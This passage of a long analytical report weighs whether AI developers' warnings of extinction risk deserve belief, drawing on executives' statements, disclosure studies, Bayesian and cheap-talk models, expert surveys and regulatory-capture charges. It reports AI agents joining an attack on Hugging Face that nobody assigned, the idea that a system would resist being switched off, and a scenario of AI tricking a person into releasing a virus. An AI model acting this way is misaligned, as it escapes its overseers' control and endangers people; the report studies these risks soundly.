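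Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, makes the great majority of the chips that developers use to train large models. He told the *New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never worried about AI, because all it does is process data, and that it was "no different than how microwaves work". At a public event described in the same article he sounded less sure, and said that no AI should be able to learn without a human involved. On a podcast in January 2026 he objected to the warnings themselves, saying that respected people had done damage with end-of-the-world stories, which scare off the investment that would make AI safer and more useful. Huang has an obvious interest in that investment and a commercial quarrel with Amodei, who supports bills to restrict Nvidia's sales to China. The microwave comparison was always weak, and it looks weaker now that AI agents have attacked targets that nobody gave them.

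Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has become somewhat less dismissive of the risk. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he said "more hysterical". In April 2024 he made a narrower claim, that nothing Meta or others would be working on in the next year came close to posing an existential risk. In July 2025 he announced that Meta was pursuing superintelligence. He acknowledged that it would raise new safety concerns but did not describe them as a threat to humanity.

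Zuckerberg may also have had a political motive. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Lovely cites, Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. This account gives some support to the suspicion of a business motive that Baum reported. But Zuckerberg could have wanted to calm lawmakers while sincerely believing the danger was imaginary. Metz's account does not show that he privately accepted that the danger was real, as the tobacco companies' managers did.

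Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, told *WIRED* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast, and that its benefits would probably exceed those of the industrial revolution. In 2025 he dismissed companies' claims to have reached human-level AI as playing with benchmarks, and said he would rather look for faster economic growth. He has mostly treated AI as an economic question. Other senior people at Microsoft have taken a different position. Scott signed the extinction statement a few weeks before the *WIRED* interview, and Brad Smith, the company's president, asked for safety laws at the Dublin summit in October 2026.

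Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and chairman, called the fear of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. In December 2023 he said that AI tools were much more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. Amodei could agree with that, since his estimate of a 25% chance that things go very badly leaves a 75% chance that they don't. In October 2025 Bezos described the investment boom as a bubble but still expected enormous benefits from the technology. He has said little about why he is confident on extinction.

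Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, is the only one of the five who has made a detailed technical case. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start his own company around the end of 2025. He argues that language models lack lasting memory, the ability to plan and a grasp of the physical world, so just making them bigger will not produce human-level intelligence. He also denies that intelligence brings a desire to dominate, and expects engineers to build limits into any system that becomes very capable. In 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that talk of an existential threat was "complete B.S.", and he has accused developers of spreading fear to get regulation that suits them.

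If LeCun is right about language models, today's developers are further from superintelligence than they think, but someone may still build it by another route, as LeCun himself is trying to do. His argument about domination would apply however superintelligence was built. The usual reply is that a system can resist human control without wanting power for its own sake, because being switched off would prevent it from finishing almost any task. LeCun's answer depends on the limits working, and OpenAI said in 2023 that it did not know how to ensure that.

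Others are harder to classify. In 2023, when *60 Minutes* asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about the downsides of AI, he said humanity might at some point lose control of it. When Apple's Tim Cook was asked about extinction that year, he called for regulation without mentioning extinction. Eric Schmidt, whom Baum had listed among the sceptics, was by then speaking of an existential risk, which he defined as very many people "harmed or killed", mainly through misuse. He also wanted the United States to race China to build the technology.

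### What the largest companies put in writing

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and a random 100 from the next 900, including an annual report from every company. They used a language model to find passages that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, and people checked every result. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it publicly recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, whether or not it described a response.

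Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. For the largest 1,000, the researchers estimate the share at 62% (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%). They counted each randomly chosen company nine times because it represents nine companies of similar rank. An insurer or a mining company that omits AI risks is probably not hiding anything. It may buy AI tools and see no reason to discuss them, and the researchers warn that a company can manage a risk without disclosing it.

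The 100 largest companies included 13 developers of general-purpose AI models, among them Meta, Alibaba and Google's parent Alphabet. These developers acknowledged an average of 8.1 risks, compared with 2.9 for all 100 companies. So the companies closest to the technology were the most forthcoming, which is the opposite of what a reader of the tobacco files would expect.

But they mainly acknowledged familiar problems. Eleven of the 13 acknowledged that AI can discriminate. Only two acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system acts against human goals or values, and no other company in the top 100 did. None of the hundred acknowledged that competition might push developers to release unsafe systems, although Amodei and Altman both cite that danger as a reason for common standards.

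Saeri and colleagues compared these results with the judgments of the same 272 experts and found no clear relation between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it. Cyberattacks and weapons were a partial exception, acknowledged by 35 of the top 100 companies. But that category ranges from malware to nuclear and biological weapons, so it would include a bank that mentions hackers without warning of mass death.

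Two features of the study limit what it can show about frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed companies when the researchers drew their sample, so neither is in it. The researchers also collected most of the documents in January and February 2026, before the hacking incidents of that summer. Anthropic has since had to describe its risks to investors in a share prospectus, so a repeat of the study that included it would be a better test of whether the chief executives' warnings appear in documents for which companies are legally answerable.

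### Where the break with denial stops

The break is clearest among the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who have named extinction as a risk of their own products and, since the summer of 2026, have also asked for common rules. But OpenAI's Sam Altman largely stopped raising extinction risk in 2024, although continuing would have taken little time or effort.

Companies other than those three have broken less consistently with the older pattern of telling the public that the alarm is the real harm. Microsoft's leaders have taken different positions, and Meta has moved from ridiculing the warnings to mentioning safety in general terms. Nvidia, which supplies almost everyone in the industry, has come closest to the older pattern, but Huang's complaints fall far short of an organised campaign like the cigarette companies'. Large companies outside the AI industry have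 mostly said nothing, either to deny the danger or to warn of it.

Amodei, Altman and Brockman all warn of catastrophe but, unlike some of their critics, believe that their companies should keep building more capable AI for now. Amodei would let a government halt a particular model, and Altman and Brockman would rather give up superintelligence than lose control of it. But all three have so far left the point at which they would stop largely to their own judgment.

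## When a warning from an interested party should be believed

If a tobacco executive had announced in 1954 that cigarettes cause lung cancer, most people would have believed him, because he had access to his company's research and strong reasons to keep quiet about it. Many people reason the same way about AI executives. They think that developers know more about their systems than outsiders do and that admitting the systems are dangerous hurts the companies, so the admission must be strong evidence of danger.

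A claim is a statement against interest if the speaker could expect to lose money, standing or freedom once others believed it. American courts normally don't admit second-hand reports of what someone said, but the Federal Rules of Evidence make an exception when the speaker can't testify and the remark was so damaging to him that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it.

The hearsay exception for statements against interest is narrow. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), a driver confessed to carrying cocaine but told the police that it belonged to somebody else. The Supreme Court ruled that the exception covered only the parts of the confession that incriminated the driver himself, since people who confess often mix in claims that help them. Amodei's essays of 2026 contain a similar mixture. They say that a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet within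 a year, which is an awkward claim for a company that sells AI. They also say that democracies must build powerful AI before authoritarian states do, and that careful developers can make it safe, which is much less awkward.

The legal rule is also mainly a test of sincerity. It gives a court reason to think the speaker believed what he said, but he could still have been wrong.

### How far a warning should move a belief

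Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, shows how much a warning is worth. In terms of odds, it is:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of hearing the warning if the risk is serious, divided by the chance of hearing it if the risk is not serious. A warning that developers would issue either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind about the risk.

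Consider someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is serious, which is odds of 1 to 4. She also thinks a warning harms the company that issues it, so a company would issue one 60% of the time if the risk were serious and only 10% of the time if it were not. A warning is therefore six times as likely if the risk is serious, so hearing one raises her odds to 6 to 4, or 60%. In 100 such cases, the risk would be serious in 20, and the company would issue a warning in 12 of those. It would also issue a warning in 8 of the other 80, so 12 of the 20 warnings, or 60%, would be right.

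Now suppose that warnings also benefit the company, perhaps because they make its product sound powerful. It would then issue a warning 75% of the time if the risk were serious and 60% of the time if it were not. The ratio falls to 1.25, and her belief rises only to about 24%.

Most listeners don't know which of these situations they are in. Someone who thinks the two equally likely before hearing a warning should end up at about 33%, which is below the midpoint of 24% and 60%. The figure is lower because companies issue far more warnings when they benefit from them, so hearing a warning makes it more likely that the company benefits.

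| What the listener thinks | Chance of a warning if the risk is serious | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings are costly | 60% | 10% | 6 | 60% |
| Warnings also pay | 75% | 60% | 1.25 | 24% |
| Either is equally likely | 67.5% | 35% | 1.9 | 33% |

These percentages are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones. But they show that the argument depends heavily on whether warnings hurt the companies, which critics dispute. Even a modest suspicion that warnings help the companies removes most of the warnings' value as evidence.

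An additional warning counts in full only if it is independent of the earlier ones. A second costly warning with a likelihood ratio of 6 would raise the listener's belief from 60% to 90% if the second speaker had reached his view separately. If he was repeating the first speaker, her belief should stay at 60%. The three chief executives who signed the extinction statement in 2023 had read many of the same books and hired from the same small group of researchers, so their signatures are weaker evidence than three independent warnings would be.

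### What cheap talk can convey

Signing a statement takes a minute. Economists call a message cheap talk if it requires no sacrifice from the sender, so that sincere and insincere senders can both send it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still be informative, provided the sender and the listener want similar things.

Their model applies to a regulator who must set a rule's strictness on a scale from 0 to 100. The company knows the right level, but to the regulator every level is equally likely. The company wants the rule to be 10 points looser than it should be. If the regulator believed any number the company gave her, it would subtract 10 from the right level. She would expect that and add 10 back, so the company would subtract more, and exact numbers would soon mean nothing.

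A vaguer message can still be credible. In this example the company can credibly send at most two messages, a warning that the right level is above 70 and a reassurance that it is below 70. The regulator sets the rule at the midpoint of the range indicated, which is 85 after a warning and 35 after a reassurance. If the right level is exactly 70, the company wants 60, which is 25 points from either rule, so it is indifferent. It prefers to warn when the right level is above 70 and to reassure when it is below 70, so it tells the truth even though it would face no penalty for lying.

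The warning is more informative than the reassurance because it narrows the right level to a range of 30 points rather than 70. But if the company wants the rule 10 points stricter than is right, perhaps because strict rules would shut out smaller rivals, the dividing line moves from 70 to 30. A warning then means only that the right level is above 30. If the company's preferred rule is at least 25 points stricter or looser than the right one, the regulator learns nothing from either message.

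The political scientist Randall Calvert reached a related conclusion in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), which asks why a politician might sensibly consult an adviser known to favour one side. He argued that when such an adviser recommends the other side, the recommendation is much more informative than the same advice from a neutral person.

For example, suppose a neutral adviser recommends stopping 80% of dangerous projects and 20% of safe ones. His advice to stop has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises a 20% suspicion of danger to 50%. An adviser who loves new projects recommends stopping only 30% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the safe ones. When he says stop, the ratio is 15 and the suspicion rises to 79%. His usual advice to go ahead is nearly worthless, since it lowers the suspicion only from 20% to 15%. The same advice from the neutral adviser would lower it to about 6%.

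By this reasoning, a warning from Jensen Huang, who has told the public not to worry, would be more informative than another from Amodei, who is known for issuing them. Huang's reassurances should reassure people very little.

Both models assume that the listener knows which way the speaker is biased. The public can't be sure of this with AI companies. A company needs customers, investors, safety-minded recruits and the goodwill of governments, and a warning may help it with some of these audiences and hurt it with others.

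### Experiments on speakers who argue against their interest

Psychologists have tested whether people give more weight to such speakers. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966) gave participants a statement on how much power courts and prosecutors should have. Some participants thought it came from a convicted criminal and others thought it came from a respected public official. Each speaker argued for tougher courts in some versions and more lenient courts in others. When the criminal argued for leniency, opinion moved slightly the other way. When he argued for tougher courts, he was about as persuasive as the official.

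Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) had participants read a political speech that took a pro-environmental position. They told some participants that the speaker had a background in business or in environmental causes, and others that he had been addressing business people or environmentalists. Participants who had been led to expect a pro-business speech thought the speaker more honest or objective, and the speech changed their opinions more.

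The two kinds of background information correspond to two reasons for distrusting a speaker. He has a reporting bias if he knows the truth but may not tell it, for instance because he wants to please his audience. He has a knowledge bias if his experience has given him a distorted picture, so that he may be wrong even when he is honest. An executive who warns customers and investors about his own product gives them less reason to suspect a reporting bias, but there is still reason to suspect a knowledge bias if he has spent fifteen years among people who expect superintelligence.

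In these experiments, researchers measured opinions soon after people had read a single message. The speaker's interest was also obvious. Participants were unlikely to think that a criminal secretly profits from tough courts, but many people do think that AI companies profit from alarm. The experiments therefore support the prediction that warnings will persuade people who think the warnings are against the speaker's interest.

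### What developers know

Developers know some things that outsiders cannot, because they can test models months before release and they hold the records of what their systems did. The public learned that OpenAI's agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI disclosed it. Outsiders could then check the account. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

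To cause human extinction, AI would have to become much more capable, work against people's intentions, obtain some physical means of killing, and overcome whatever governments and other people did to stop it. Developers have special knowledge of the first step and some of the second, but the rest involves biology, infrastructure and politics.

One common scenario is an engineered plague. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests that a superintelligent system might trick a human into making and releasing a deadly virus, since many people already ask AI which laboratory experiments to run. The experiments would still have to succeed, and Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that they would. He compares the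 task to assembling Lego without instructions, and says the sequence, temperature and environment all have to be right for it to work.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable, so that somebody can prove or disprove them. Otherwise, she said, they resemble religious arguments. This is a fair criticism of a bare claim of a 10% chance of extinction, but it is less fair to the claims behind such an estimate, some of which researchers can test, such as whether AI agents attack targets that nobody gave them.

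General skill at forecasting doesn't settle the matter either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for the AI specialists. On a nearer question, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. This is a reason to take people who know the technology seriously about how fast it will improve, but it is weak evidence about whether fast improvement would end in extinction.

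Some AI experts may also underrate the danger because they have never studied the arguments for it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and asked how well they knew several ideas from safety research. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. The respondents least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with such ideas.

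People who already find a danger plausible are more likely to read about it, so the worried respondents' familiarity with the subject may be a result of their worry, and more reading might not persuade the sceptics. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning than the others did. The sample is also weak, because only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and the ten or so safety researchers who did came mostly from one fellowship programme in Cambridge. Even so, the respondents were less divided than the public debate suggests. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% also thought that people generally overstate them.

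### Who goes to work for an AI developer

When the safety researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes his post and reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the chance at about 50% but gave no time frame. It also cites a press report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

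Employees who warn of catastrophe are probably sincere. But people who think superintelligence is a fantasy are unlikely to apply for jobs building it safely. Suppose that 30% of AI researchers expect superintelligence soon, and that they are five times as likely as other researchers to join a frontier developer. About 68% of the developer's staff would then expect it soon, even before seeing any internal documents. A poll of the staff would seem to reflect inside knowledge but would mostly reflect who had applied.

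Staff who speak publicly are an even smaller group. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, recorded interviews with 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had published 12 of them when SMARTmania described the project. Palisade says the sample is not representative, because it approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were most likely to accept, and members of safety teams were overrepresented. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

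Safety staff also select themselves by staying in the job. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high, and said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. People who have stopped believing this about their own work have presumably left already. So a developer's remaining safety staff will tend to believe both that the danger is great and that their presence helps. The second belief suits the employer, so it does not gain credibility as a statement against interest.

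### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

If developers' warnings came only from self-interest or hiring, people outside the companies should be much less worried. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the 2023 statement should be taken seriously partly because many of its expert signatories are independent of the industry.

Hinton and Bengio are the best-known examples. Hinton worked part-time for Google for a decade and left in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on the company. He has since won a Nobel Prize, and has little to gain professionally by telling people that his life's work may have been a mistake. Asked about a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone, potentially within a decade, he told the BBC that "it doesn't seem unreasonable to me", according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* Bengio has stayed in academic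 life in Montreal. He founded a non-profit, LawZero, that needs donors who are worried about AI, so he does have a stake, but he doesn't make money when a frontier developer sells more of its product.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio's support makes the warnings harder to dismiss as marketing, but it is less useful as a second opinion on the probability of catastrophe. Neither man has regular access to the newest unreleased systems, and both have drawn on safety arguments that developers' staff know well. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with them, thinks the danger is close to zero, so someone who defers to distinguished pioneers still has to decide which of the three to believe.

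### What AI researchers in general think

Surveys avoid the problem of picking famous names. The longest-running series comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has asked published AI researchers about the future of the field four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026.

According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading conferences and journals. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. In one question, respondents estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 10%, up from 5% in 2023,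 and the mean was about 18%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

Amodei's public figure of 25% is higher than most researchers' estimates, but about a quarter of them gave one at least as high. The comparison is loose because his figure was not limited to extinction and loss of human power. The executives could have influenced the respondents, who had been hearing warnings for more than a year. But they can't have had much influence on the 2016 survey, which took place six years before ChatGPT, when there was no large AI industry to promote. Researchers' concern was already substantial then, with a median estimate of a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

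The survey's results do not simply reflect the views of developers' own staff. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably underrepresents researchers at frontier companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues it drew on.

The answers show no consensus. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of respondents in the latest round gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that a layman can usually trust experts when they agree, but that experts in this field can't agree on anything. One of his readers replied that 2% and 17% chances of extinction would justify much the same policy of trying to make the chance far smaller. The reply is persuasive for most of the range, but it does not help anyone choose between the extremes, since people who think the risk is one in a million have little reason to accept expensive precautions.

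Some other answers suggest that researchers' forecasts are fragile. Respondents' median date for even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the median was 2098. A machine that is better and cheaper at every task could presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to justify. If a change of wording can move a date by half a century, small differences between estimates of extinction risk mean very little.

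### Criticism of the surveys

AI Impacts has received money from organisations associated with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that gives a high priority to extinction risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to the 2023 round of its survey from researchers who were invited to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American society, declined after reading the questions. He objected that some required respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face noted that the survey left out the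 main conferences on AI ethics, and she suspected that it attracted junior people and those keen to be heard.

Dietterich's point about careful analysis is hard to answer, and Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, largely accepts it. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* she calls the answers rough estimates. She argues they are still worth asking for because people used to claim that nobody in AI was worried, and because governments already act on guesses about the future, whether or not they admit it.

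The objection about who replies could be more damaging. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey. With a 10% response rate, this could matter a great deal. In the latest round, some 760 people gave extinction or disempowerment a chance of at least 10%, which is about 4% of the addresses AI Impacts wrote to. These figures alone don't rule out the possibility that nearly everyone else is unconcerned.

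Grace's reply concerns the 2023 round, when 15% responded. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so not many people could have quit because extinction came up. Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had no obvious reason to seek out a survey on the subject, and their median answer was also 5%. She found that women and people who had taken their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond, but their absence would not bias the results in the same direction, because women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, while people with first degrees from Asia gave higher estimates of the risk.

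These checks make it unlikely that committed campaigners produced the 2023 median, but they do not show what the 85% who did not respond thought. The response rate has since fallen.

Surveys that use other methods have less dramatic results, but they don't contradict the AI Impacts survey. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A person can think that there is a 10% chance of disaster and still worry more about something that is already happening. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

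The 272 experts in the MIT and Queensland study considered a shorter period and a lower threshold for disaster. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continue. With practical precautions, they estimated that five would still have a chance above 10%.

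The newest figures come from a survey of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. Almost half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The sample is too small to show whether opinion has changed since 2024.

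Anyone who accepts the AI Impacts results, even roughly, has reason to take the risk seriously without hearing it from the chief executives. The developers' warnings then matter most when they concern things outsiders cannot observe, such as how unreleased models behave and how fast AI is speeding up its own development. Embedded evaluators could check those claims.

### How the public judges the speakers

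Americans don't much trust AI companies. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 82% of voters said they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. The Pew Research Center, which does not campaign for regulation, reported in April 2025 that 59% of American adults and 55% of the AI experts it surveyed had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

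These questions are about conduct, so a low score need not mean that people disbelieve the warnings. Someone who thinks AI companies are reckless may readily believe them when they say their product is dangerous. The criminal in the 1966 experiment was persuasive when he argued for tougher courts, even though he had no general reputation for honesty. But someone who thinks executives will say anything for money may treat the warning as another sales pitch.

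To test this directly, researchers would show the same warning to randomly chosen groups but attribute it to a different speaker for each, such as a chief executive, an employee who has just resigned, a professor with no ties to industry or a government scientist. They would also have to ask people what they thought the speaker stood to gain. Otherwise, if the chief executive persuaded few people, it could be because they thought he was lying, or because they thought he was honest but knew too little outside computing.

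Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed Americans about the 2023 extinction statement and found that 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample to explain their answers, which gives some evidence on why people reject a warning. In that sample 31% disagreed, and *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts their reasons. The most common, given by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more, especially climate change. About 23% said that AI would not cause extinction, and 22% that it was not a threat yet. Fewer than one in ten said that people would keep control of AI, and about 3% called the idea science fiction.

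Distrust of the signatories is not among these themes. This is only weak evidence that distrust was unimportant, because the question was about the statement itself, and someone who read one sentence about pandemics and nuclear war might not have thought about who signed it. The explanations do suggest that a more credible speaker would not have won over everyone, since a person who thinks climate change is more urgent can believe everything an AI executive says and still disagree with the statement.

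Greater credibility might have helped with some of the others. One respondent wrote that companies "clearly can control exactly what it does", because most AI products filter out illegal or sexual content. OpenAI had already said in July 2023 that it had no solution for controlling a superintelligent system, and a developer's admission is about the best evidence there can be on that question.

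## Whether the warnings serve the companies that issue them

A developer's warning is weak evidence of danger if the company would gain from issuing it whether or not the danger is real. Critics have suggested that warnings could advertise a product as powerful, bring in rules that only large companies can afford to follow, or draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Critics often make these charges together, but each, if true, would show up differently in the timing of the warnings, the companies' lobbying and public opinion.

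### Danger as a sales pitch

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. The central passage appears in Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. Vinsel complained about academics and journalists who believe a company's claims about the power of its technology and merely turn the promise into a threat. For example, a critic who writes that a social network can control people's minds is repeating what the company that runs it wants advertisers to think. LeCun (2023) recommended the essay as excellent.

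Others have since applied the idea to the companies. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* describes the claim that new technologies could ruin us all as "what people tell you when they're selling something." A chief executive who says that his next model might end civilisation also implies that it will be the most powerful product ever made. Investors can buy into that power now, while the catastrophe is still in the future and does him no harm.

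In an early example, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the largest version, because people might use it to produce fake news and spam. The company's caution may have been genuine, but it also won the model a great deal of press coverage, and some researchers called the decision a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full version that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

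The warnings began before the companies had anything to sell, which is evidence against explaining them as hype. Altman's blog post came out ten months before OpenAI existed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, wrote in his 2008 doctoral thesis that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power. However, a belief that predates a company can still help it. OpenAI's founders raised their first money partly from people who feared AI, above all Elon Musk, and attracted researchers by promising to build it safely.

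The timing of later statements also fits poorly with the charge that companies use fear to attract investors. A company doing so would presumably use more of it when raising money. Altman's essay of September 2024 did not mention extinction, though it appeared days before OpenAI announced a $6.6 billion funding round. Amodei's two essays on pacing the frontier came out before and after Anthropic's share sale, so their timing is consistent with either view. Nvidia profits from almost any excitement about AI, so it would have a strong reason to spread alarm if alarm attracted investment, but Huang says that it scares investors away.

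The charge that the warnings are advertising is more convincing for some than for others. A company that says its model can find flaws in any bank's software is describing a skill that banks and armies might pay for, but it admits a defect when it says its agents attacked a target nobody gave them. The venture capitalist David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, is one of the developers' harshest critics. Yet in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes at length, he wrote that the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably, which would make warnings about loss of control poor advertising.

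### Rules that keep out rivals

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then licensed American airlines. It had not allowed any new company onto the main long-distance routes since Congress created it in 1938.

In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained how such rules can win public support. Baptists in the American South campaigned against Sunday sales of alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained because the ban closed their legal competitors on Sundays. The Baptists supplied the moral argument, and politicians could please both groups with one law.

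The investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea of Baptists and bootleggers to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists are the people who sincerely fear the technology. His bootleggers are the chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a few AI companies and shut out start-ups and open-source projects. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested in many start-ups, though it also owns a stake in OpenAI.

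Warnings could benefit a large developer if they led to rules with fixed costs, which are harder for smaller rivals to bear. Suppose that audits and safety tests cost every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $40 million. If the rule drives out rivals who would have cost the large company $300 million in profit, the company comes out $280 million ahead. It might therefore lobby for the rule even if it did nothing for safety. But a rule that applied only to very expensive models would exempt the start-up and remove most of the large company's advantage.

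In 2023 LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for regulatory capture. He thinks that a few companies controlling AI would be worse than anything the three men warn about, because AI "will mediate all of our information diet", as he says in a report by the broadcaster TVW. He worked at the time for Meta, which had a direct interest in the question because it gave away the weights of its models (the numbers a model learns in training), and strict rules on release could have ended that.

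Sacks has made this accusation most forcefully. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account, collects his statements. In May 2025 he said that Anthropic took legitimate concerns and hyped them beyond the evidence. That October he accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he attacked a plan for an industry-funded regulator as a "DMV for AI", comparing it to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He said Amodei and Hassabis were behind the plan. When Amodei published his proposals for Congress in November, Sacks again called them regulatory capture. According to an Axios report on Ya Libnan, he wrote that large developers could absorb the fixed costs, but that the rules would not work for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use.

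Sacks also has a financial interest in AI. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that government ethics officials made his venture firm sell only some of its AI holdings. The firm still owned stakes in many AI start-ups and in Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. Some administration officials privately looked into whether he could profit by blocking regulation.

His objection is right about part of Amodei's plan, since risk assessments and outside evaluators cost a small developer about as much as a large one. But the waiting period Amodei proposed between models would be hardest on the companies with the best models, as would a government power to halt training. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the plan as covering frontier companies. If Congress wrote it that way, a small firm adapting a model for hospitals would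 pay little. Axios adds that safety advocates see real risks in smaller models, especially ones that anybody can download and alter. If they are right, some of the money small developers had to spend would improve safety.

Sacks raised another possibility in September, that the companies want an approval process to replace product liability. A developer whose product helped cause a huge cyberattack could face ruinous lawsuits, and a government certificate that protected it from them would be worth far more than the tests cost. This accusation is unusually easy to check, because anyone can read a bill to see whether it limits liability.

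### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

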